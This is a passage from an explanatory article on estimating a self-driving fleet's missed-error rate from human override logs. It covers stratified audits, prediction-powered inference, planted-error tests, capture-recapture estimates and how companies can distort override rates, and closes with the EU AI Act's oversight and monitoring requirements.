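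| Data | Targeted strata | Random sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kenyan wildlife records** | 603 | 814 | 26% |
| **CIFAR-10N** (images) | 790 | 980 | 19% |
| **ReImageNet** (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 9% |
| **CleanCoNLL** (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 4% |

An older method with a similar guarantee needed 4,021 reviews for the Kenyan records, so most of the improvement came from better statistics rather than from the choice of records. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that targeting reduces the number of reviews only slightly when the strata have similar amounts of uncertainty. Targeting should work relatively well for override strata because their error shares differ so much.

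### Prediction-powered inference

If the company has already audited a simple random sample, it can still use its override log to improve the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines an easily obtained but imperfect measure of every case with trusted labels for a few. It averages the imperfect measure over all cases, then adds the average correction found in the labelled ones. For means, this is the difference estimator, a long-established technique in survey research.

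The override value is 1 if someone overrode the prediction and 0 otherwise, and the expert's label is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The correction for each audited case is the expert's label minus the override value, which is +1 for a missed error, −1 for an unneeded override and 0 when the person and the expert agree. A random audit of 1,000 cases would contain about four missed errors and five unneeded overrides, so the average correction would be about −0.1 percentage points. Adding that to the override rate of 1.095% gives an error rate of about 1%.

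The standard error is 0.299 percentage points, only slightly lower than the 0.315 from an audit that ignores the overrides. An ordinary audit is imprecise because the number of errors in the sample varies by chance. Here the uncertainty comes from the number of disagreements between the person and the expert, which are almost as common as errors (0.895% of cases compared with 1%).

If more cautious drivers overrode 0.8% of correct predictions instead of 0.5%, there would be more disagreements than errors, and the method would make the estimate less precise, with the standard error rising to 0.345. The estimate would still be right on average. Poor predictions can therefore reduce efficiency in this plain version of the method, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes them as merely failing to improve it.

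Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how strongly the cheap measure affects the estimate:

e ≈ (error share in the audit) + λ × (r − override share in the audit)

When λ is 0, the formula doesn't use the overrides, and when λ is 1, it gives the plain version. With a value in between, it corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If the random audit includes 15 overrides instead of the expected 11, it probably includes too many errors as well. The best λ in the example is 0.54, so the formula lowers the estimate by about 0.22 percentage points.

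### Why the gain depends on correlation

The best value of λ follows from the variance of a single audited case. Let Vₑ = e(1 − e) be the variance of the error label, Vᵣ = r(1 − r) the variance of the override record, and C their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Subtracting λ times the override from the label leaves a variance of

Vₑ − 2λC + λ²Vᵣ

This is smallest when λ = C/Vᵣ. Substituting that value gives

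Vₑ − C²/Vᵣ = Vₑ(1 − ρ²)

where ρ = C/√(VₑVᵣ) is the correlation between error and override. The override log therefore removes a share ρ² of the variance. If errors and overrides always coincided, ρ would be 1 and no variance would be left.

In the example, ρ is about 0.57, so ρ² is 0.32. The standard error falls from 0.315 to 0.259 percentage points, and the company needs about a third fewer reviews for the same precision. The proportional split of 11 and 989 gives the same standard error, because both methods remove the uncertainty from having too many or too few overrides in the sample. Using both would not lower it further, because all cases within an override stratum have the same override record. The split of 80 and 920 does better because it also assigns more reviews to the override cases, where each additional review reduces the standard error most.

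The covariance can also be written in terms of the supervisors' detection rate and unneeded-override rate:

C = e(1 − e)(d − f)

If d equals f, the covariance is zero and the override log can't reduce the number of reviews.

The gain also shrinks as the system improves. If only 0.1% of predictions were wrong and d and f stayed the same, ρ² would fall from 0.32 to about 0.06, because most overrides would be unnecessary. Using the log would then save only about 6% of the reviews.

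The company has to estimate λ from its own audit, which adds some uncertainty. In the example, the best λ is the error share among overridden cases minus the error share among other cases. A simple random audit would include only about 11 overrides from which to estimate it. Liu and colleagues warn that fitting such a weight to a small number of labels can make the estimate less stable. If the company can choose its cases in advance, it is usually better off with separate strata.

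### Adding other signals to the strata

Splitting cases only by override leaves 400 missed errors scattered among 98,905 cases. Other signals can help to locate them. Suppose an automatic flag marks 2% of the cases without an override, and half of the missed errors are in that 2%. The company then has three strata:

| Stratum | Predictions | Errors | Reviews | Errors expected in the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
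| **Overridden** | 1,095 | 600 | 98 | 54 |
| **Flagged, not overridden** | 1,978 | 200 | 108 | 11 |
| **Neither** | 96,927 | 200 | 794 | 2 |

The standard error falls from 0.216 to 0.175 percentage points. Without the flag, the same improvement would take about 1,500 reviews instead of 1,000. With the flag, the experts would also see about 13 missed errors instead of four, which gives them a better idea of what people overlook.

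The flag can be useful even if it produces many false alarms. In this example, about 90% of the flagged cases were correct predictions. The estimate is still right on average because the experts decide which predictions were wrong, and the flag only affects which cases they review.

Model confidence is one possible signal. Choi and colleagues tested it on 8,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, asking OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to state how likely each of its answers was to be correct. They divided the answers into confidence bands and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each to estimate the model's accuracy, which was actually 80.54%. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each band received the same number of reviews, 2.46 when reviews were proportional to band size, and 2.41 with the best possible split. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about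 2.8 points, so the bands made the estimates slightly more accurate under the last two methods. Equal allocation made them considerably less accurate because most answers fell into one or two bands, which received too few reviews.

The stated confidence didn't need to be accurate. On a second set of questions, which included images, every model was overconfident on average, by as much as 59.6 percentage points. An overconfident model can still be useful for this purpose if it is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Errors that the model makes with full confidence limit the gains.

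Hard braking by the car is easy to record, but an attentive driver would notice it too, so it may mostly flag errors that drivers already catch unless they are distracted. Disagreement between models is more promising for driving. After each trip, a company could run a second, larger model over the recordings and flag moments where its forecasts differ from the car's. This could find errors that never affected the car's motion and that no driver could have seen. It would miss errors that both models make, which are likely if they were trained on the same data. A flag for repeated changes in an object's classification would have marked the pedestrian in Tempe more than four seconds before the crash.

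Each additional signal multiplies the number of strata. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes's method to three screening tests. Three yes-or-no signals give eight combinations, some of which may contain hardly any cases. Liu and colleagues found that with 100 human judgements, using 40 strata left 30 of them with only two judgements each, and that using fewer strata gave better estimates.

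Once the strata use the signals well, more complicated corrections add little. With ten score groups, Liu and colleagues found that even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. The grouping mattered more, since sampling without it gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher in sets of human preferences between AI responses.

A company also can't add a signal partway through and start reviewing the cases it flags more often within an existing stratum. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (Serdyukova, 2026) requires every case in a stratum to have the same probability of review. If the probabilities differ, the analyst needs to know each one and weight the results accordingly.

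### When the audit finds few errors or none

With only four missed errors, chance can change the result substantially. In repeated audits of 920 cases without an override, experts would find between one and eight missed errors about 96% of the time. The company would estimate that its drivers catch 85% of errors if the experts found one missed error, and 41% if they found eight.

The Wald interval is unreliable with so few errors. An exact calculation based on four errors in 920 reviews gives a 95% interval from about 120 to 1,100 missed errors in the full log. The interval extends much further above the estimate of 430 than below it, so the company could be greatly underestimating the number of missed errors.

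Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. In their cancer example, the scan's estimated detection rate would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsies from patients with normal scans revealed cancer, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

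A review of 920 cases can find no errors even when some of the 98,905 cases are wrong. If a share p of the cases are wrong, the chance of drawing 920 correct ones is (1 − p)⁹²⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/920, or 0.33%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 320 missed errors among the 98,905 cases. The running example has 400 missed errors, and an audit of this size would find none of them about 2% of the time.

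Lowering the limit to ten missed errors would take about 26,000 reviews that find none. These calculations also assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that the company doesn't stop reviewing because it likes the results so far.

Serious errors can be much rarer than this. If two of the 400 missed errors could have killed someone, 920 random reviews would have less than a 2% chance of including either. The car's safety depends on those two cases even though they barely change the error rate. Serdyukova makes a similar point about document searches, where low variance is not enough to rule out a problem because "a rare observation can produce a large jump".

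Counting serious errors more heavily can direct reviews toward the strata where those errors are more likely. Lin and colleagues do this for the Kenyan records, where mistaking cattle for a lion affects the biodiversity score more than confusing two common, closely related species. To estimate measures like this score, their method needed 36% to 71% fewer reviews than random sampling. But a company can only prioritize dangers it can describe in advance, and it may not know where to look for a type of error that has never appeared in its data.

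For those errors, the company needs evidence from outside the audit, such as the footage from Austin's school buses. Once an outside source has revealed a problem, the company can search its own recordings for similar cases and review them as a separate stratum. A random audit of all Waymo's driving might not include any encounters with stopped school buses. If Waymo searched for these encounters and found 500, it could review all of them and learn their error rate with no sampling error.

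## Keeping the estimate valid over time

An audit measures the detection rate d and the unneeded-override rate f for one group of drivers, on one set of routes, with one version of the software. The drivers, routes and software can all change within weeks, so a company that wants to keep using its override rate has to keep auditing.

### A monthly cycle

Suppose the fleet in the running example makes 100,000 predictions a month. Its monitoring could follow four steps:

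1. The company counts overrides, and opportunities to override, for each driver, area and software version.
2. Experts review a random audit sample from both strata every month, whatever the override rate does.
3. If the rate in any group moves further than it normally does from month to month, up or down, experts review extra cases from that group.
4. Analysts use the reviews to work out whether the software, the drivers or the mix of cases changed.

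The second step catches changes that the override rate hides, such as a rise in errors that coincides with a fall in d.

Most companies will investigate a rise in the override rate, but a fall looks like good news. In the running example, the rate falls to 0.80% whether errors halve or d drops to 30%. The usual audit of about 920 cases without an override would find around two missed errors if errors had halved and six or seven if d had dropped. With a cutoff of four, the analyst would reach the wrong conclusion by chance about 11% of the time. Tripling the number of cases reviewed would cut that to about 3% at most, so the third step calls for more reviews.

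### Finding out what changed

| Cause | What the company would typically see |
|---|---|
| **Mix of cases** | The total rate changes, but the rates within each area and road type don't |
| **Software** | The rate changes only in updated cars, and the audit finds a different error rate |
| **Drivers** | The rate changes in updated and older cars alike, and the audit finds a different d or f but a similar error rate |

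The company can first check the mix of roads by recalculating this month's override rate with last month's share of each road type. It can then separate the effect of the software from that of the drivers by installing an update in a randomly chosen half of the cars and having the same people drive cars from both halves for a few weeks. It's better not to tell drivers which version they have, because they may watch a new one more closely.

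A change in the mix of cases doesn't show whether the predictions got worse. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied an income-prediction model trained on Californian data to South Dakota and Washington, DC. The average inputs in the two places differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 27.8% in South Dakota and 14.9% in Washington, compared with 17.1% in California.

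People who know the business can often explain a change when the data alone don't show its cause. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. The shop's own advertising may bring in younger customers without making the model less accurate, while a competitor's campaign may change how young customers behave and make the model's predictions wrong. The paper proposes asking staff in advance which events could affect the model and how each would change the data, so that software can later suggest the most likely explanation. The idea was tested only on simulated events. A car company's list might include the first snow, the start of the school term and any new instruction to drivers.

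### Deciding when to buy labels

*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) presents an early method for deciding when to pay experts for labels. The method takes an anomaly score, such as a measure of how much the model's confidence has shifted, and ranks each new score against all earlier ones. It requests labels more often when the score is unusually high. The budget sets the highest labelling rate, and the largest acceptable monitoring error sets the lowest.

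The minimum labelling rate is important because a model's accuracy can fall without any visible change in its inputs, and a policy that requests labels only after an anomaly would miss this. Ginart and colleagues compared their method, MLDEMON, with such a policy and with labelling at fixed intervals, on eight streams of data that included spam email and photographs of people in masks. MLDEMON had the best trade-off between labels and accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons. The anomaly-only policy sometimes did slightly better when the anomaly score was informative, but on average it was 62% worse than the best of the three.

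An override rate could serve as the anomaly score. However, the method's theoretical guarantees assume that accuracy changes gradually, but a software update can change it overnight. The method also assumes that experts answer immediately and are always right.

If experts review one case in every 100, a change just after a review goes unexamined for the next 99 cases. In later work, Cao proves that, under certain conditions, no rule based only on past reviews can avoid a delay of this size, but a rule that also responds to changes in the inputs, which can be observed without a review, can. In Cao's design, input changes can trigger more reviews but never an alarm, because only the experts' labels show whether the error rate has risen. A second channel keeps requesting labels in case the error rate rises without a change in the inputs. A harmless input change can trigger a review of nearly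 every case, so a company expanding to a new city would need to cap its extra reviews.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) splits each batch of labels between cases similar to the model's recent errors and cases from areas that nobody has checked for a while. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) focuses on very low error rates, which are closer to those in driving. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a few recent labels to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is too high, the system hands cases to people, and the operator may go back to an older version or retrain the model.

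*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses disagreement between plausible versions of the model, rather than labels, to look for failures. The method's guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Using such a method to trigger reviews would be safer than using it to replace them.

### Planting known errors

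The most direct way to measure d is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the US introduction of *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

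*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared results from 1.2 million planted items, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who caught more planted items also caught more real ones. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who catches 90% of planted items will catch 90% of real threats.

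That difference greatly affects the estimate of missed errors. In the running example, reviewers have confirmed 600 caught errors. If the company believed that d was 90% but it was really 79%, it would estimate 67 missed errors instead of about 160.

Planted items may be easier to find partly because some look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted items. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it had placed the item in a bag. Screeners may also recognize pictures they have seen before.

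Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items per person were enough for a rough comparison of individual screeners. When a score affects someone's job, they recommend greater precision, which required from 159 to more than 700 items per person. A fleet-wide value of d needs fewer per person, because the company can pool everyone's results. The airport data couldn't be used to estimate f, because the system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those had too much liquid or an unseparated laptop.

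Planting items also affects the measured d. The software put items in 2.9% of bags at this airport, far more often than real bombs appear, partly to keep screeners from missing rare threats. The measured d therefore applies only while the planting continues. It also depends on how long screeners have been working. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes and then got worse at an increasing rate.

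Planting an error in a car on a public road could kill someone, so car companies have to use simulators or closed tracks. A driver in a simulator knows that nobody can get hurt and probably expects something to go wrong. Errors are also much more frequent in an hour-long session with five of them than in months of driving in which almost nothing happens. The simulated d is likely to be too high, so a company should treat it as a rough upper limit.

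Remote agents are much easier to test. A company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the real questions agents receive, without any car acting on the replies. Doing this with scenes of stopped school buses would measure how often agents make the mistake that one agent made in Austin.

### Comparing two sets of detections

A company can also estimate d by finding errors in a second way and checking how many of those its drivers caught. Suppose drivers catch 600 errors in a month. A larger model searches all the recordings, and experts confirm 500 errors among the cases it flags, 300 of which the drivers had also caught. If the two methods are independent, drivers caught about 300 in 500 of all errors, so d is 60%. The total number of errors is then

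600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

Together, the two methods found 800 different errors, which leaves about 200 that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

The estimate is too low when both methods miss the same hard cases. Suppose half of the 1,000 errors are easy and half are hard:

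| | Total | Found by drivers | Found by the model | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy errors** | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| **Hard errors** | 500 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| **All errors** | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 390 |

The formula now gives 600 × 500 / 390, or about 770 errors, and d appears to be 78%. The company would conclude that about 60 errors were missed by both methods, when the actual number is 290. Applying the formula to easy and hard errors separately gives the right total of 1,000, but only if the company can tell which errors are hard before it looks at who found them.

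If the two methods instead tend to find different kinds of error, the estimate is too high. The best second method depends on neither the driver's attention nor the car's software. The cameras on Austin's school buses met this condition, although they could find only one kind of error.

### Mistakes by the experts

Even very careful reviewers can greatly overestimate the number of missed errors, because almost all the cases without an override are correct predictions. Suppose experts wrongly mark 0.5% of correct predictions as errors. In 920 cases without an override, they would find the four real errors and mislabel about five correct predictions. The company would then estimate about 925 missed errors instead of 430, and d would appear to be 39% instead of 58%.

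Reviewers also shouldn't know whether anyone overrode the system. A reviewer who sees a driver grab the wheel will look harder for a mistake and may assume there was one. To prevent this, the company can end each takeover clip just before the driver intervenes and end the other clips at similar moments. If a reviewer needs to see what happened next, for example whether a cyclist yielded, they can record a first judgement, watch the rest and record a second one.

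Two people should judge each case separately, and a third should settle any disagreement. Discussion can produce an agreed label, as it did in the Seoul alert study, but that label may still be wrong.

The published interval should account for cases that reviewers can't settle. Suppose they agree on four missed errors among the 920 cases and can't settle three others. Counting only the agreed errors gives an estimate of about 430 missed errors in the full log, while counting all seven gives about 750. Chance variation widens the plausible range to about 120 to 1,500. An interval based only on the four agreed errors would have an upper limit of about 1,100.

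The company can measure its experts' mistakes by adding cases with known answers to their queue. Planting errors in this queue puts nobody at risk. The company can then adjust the audit results the same way it uses d and f to correct an override rate, though it would need many known correct cases to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.5%.

### Looking at the results again and again

A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so a company that calculates a separate interval every week has about a 93% chance of at least one miss in a year. Recalculating the interval as a single sample grows causes a similar problem. After ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval has missed is about 19% instead of 5%. A team that stops reviewing as soon as it likes the result is exploiting these extra chances of error, even if unintentionally.

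*Confidence sequences* solve the problem by providing a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often anyone looks and whenever the audit stops. Lin and colleagues build theirs from imaginary bets. For each possible error rate, one gambler bets that the true rate is higher and another bets that it is lower. Both start with $1 and win or lose money with each expert label.

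If the rate they bet against is the true one, the bets are fair, and neither gambler can expect to make money. A gambler who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a one in 40 chance of ever turning $1 into $40. The auditor therefore rules out any rate against which either gambler has reached $40, and the remaining rates form the interval. With two gamblers, the chance of ever ruling out the true rate is at most 5%.

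This protection usually makes each interval wider than an ordinary one from the same data. Lin and colleagues also designed their method for a fixed set of records, but a fleet's error rate can change. A sequence that continued through a software update would mix the old version's errors with the new one's. The company should start a new sequence for each version, or use a method that relies only on recent labels, such as *Drift-to-Action Controllers*.

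### When a system changes its own data

A prediction can look wrong because people acted on it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If the model rates a patient as high-risk, the doctor may schedule an early follow-up, which may keep the patient out of hospital. An analyst who compares the prediction with the outcome would then count a useful warning as a false alarm.

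In simulations, Feng and colleagues made the model worse partway through and compared ways of detecting the change. A method that ignored the doctors' influence was the fastest when the change affected all patients, because the model's measured accuracy had already dropped when doctors started using it. In other cases, it was among the slowest.

One remedy is to assign some follow-up appointments at random, so that doctors' choices no longer determine which outcomes the analyst sees. This didn't always speed up detection. Another remedy is to estimate how doctors choose and adjust for it, while monitoring separately for changes in their behavior. Of the methods that made this adjustment, the most consistently sensitive one checked whether the model's predictions were overconfident for particular groups of patients.

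Adjusting for people's choices about when to override works only if they sometimes choose differently in similar cases. If test drivers take over at every railroad crossing, there are no crossings without a takeover to compare. A car company can't randomly forbid takeovers to create them, so it has to rely on replays and expert judgements.

Fixing the errors that drivers catch also lowers d, because a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that drivers miss. Suppose engineers use the override log to eliminate half of the 600 errors that drivers catch in the running example, but none of the 400 they miss. Drivers then catch 300 of the 700 remaining errors, so d falls from 60% to 43% even though the drivers are as attentive as before. A company that still used 60% would estimate 500 errors instead of 700.

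### When the rate becomes a target

A company can reduce its override rate by making overrides harder or by discouraging staff from using them. Suppose managers criticize drivers for unnecessary takeovers, and d, the share of errors that drivers override, falls from 60% to 40%, while f, the share of correct decisions they override, falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. The override rate drops by 41%, from 1.095% to 0.65%, but missed errors rise from 400 to 600 per 1,000 errors.

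Something similar happened in American health insurance. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, an investigation for the news site STAT, that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and didn't decide coverage. But under a target like that, a low override rate would show mainly that staff were meeting the target.

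Scores from planted errors can create bad incentives too. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their results, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could learn to look for the flaws in planted images instead of searching for weapons.

Relabelling is harder to notice because drivers and software can behave as before. A company can reclassify takeovers as routine, much as California's rules gave companies some discretion over which ones to report. To guard against this, the company should keep the raw record of every event, publish counts under both the old and new definitions when it changes one, and include relabelled events in the random audit.

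The best protection against suppressed overrides is to report the estimated number of missed errors next to the override rate, since suppressing overrides raises that estimate. Auditors' bonuses shouldn't depend on either figure. Managers also shouldn't punish drivers for individual takeovers that turn out to be unneeded, because a cautious driver will make many.

### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that human supervisors can disregard, override or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

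Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale by collecting and analyzing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The Act doesn't require anyone to calculate an override rate, estimate d or audit cases without an override. A company could therefore build an override button that meets Article 14 and never find out how often people fail to press it.

Most of the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

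Self-driving cars are largely outside these duties because they have their own EU approval rules. When the European Commission adds to these rules, it must take into account the Act's design requirements, which include human oversight but not Article 72.
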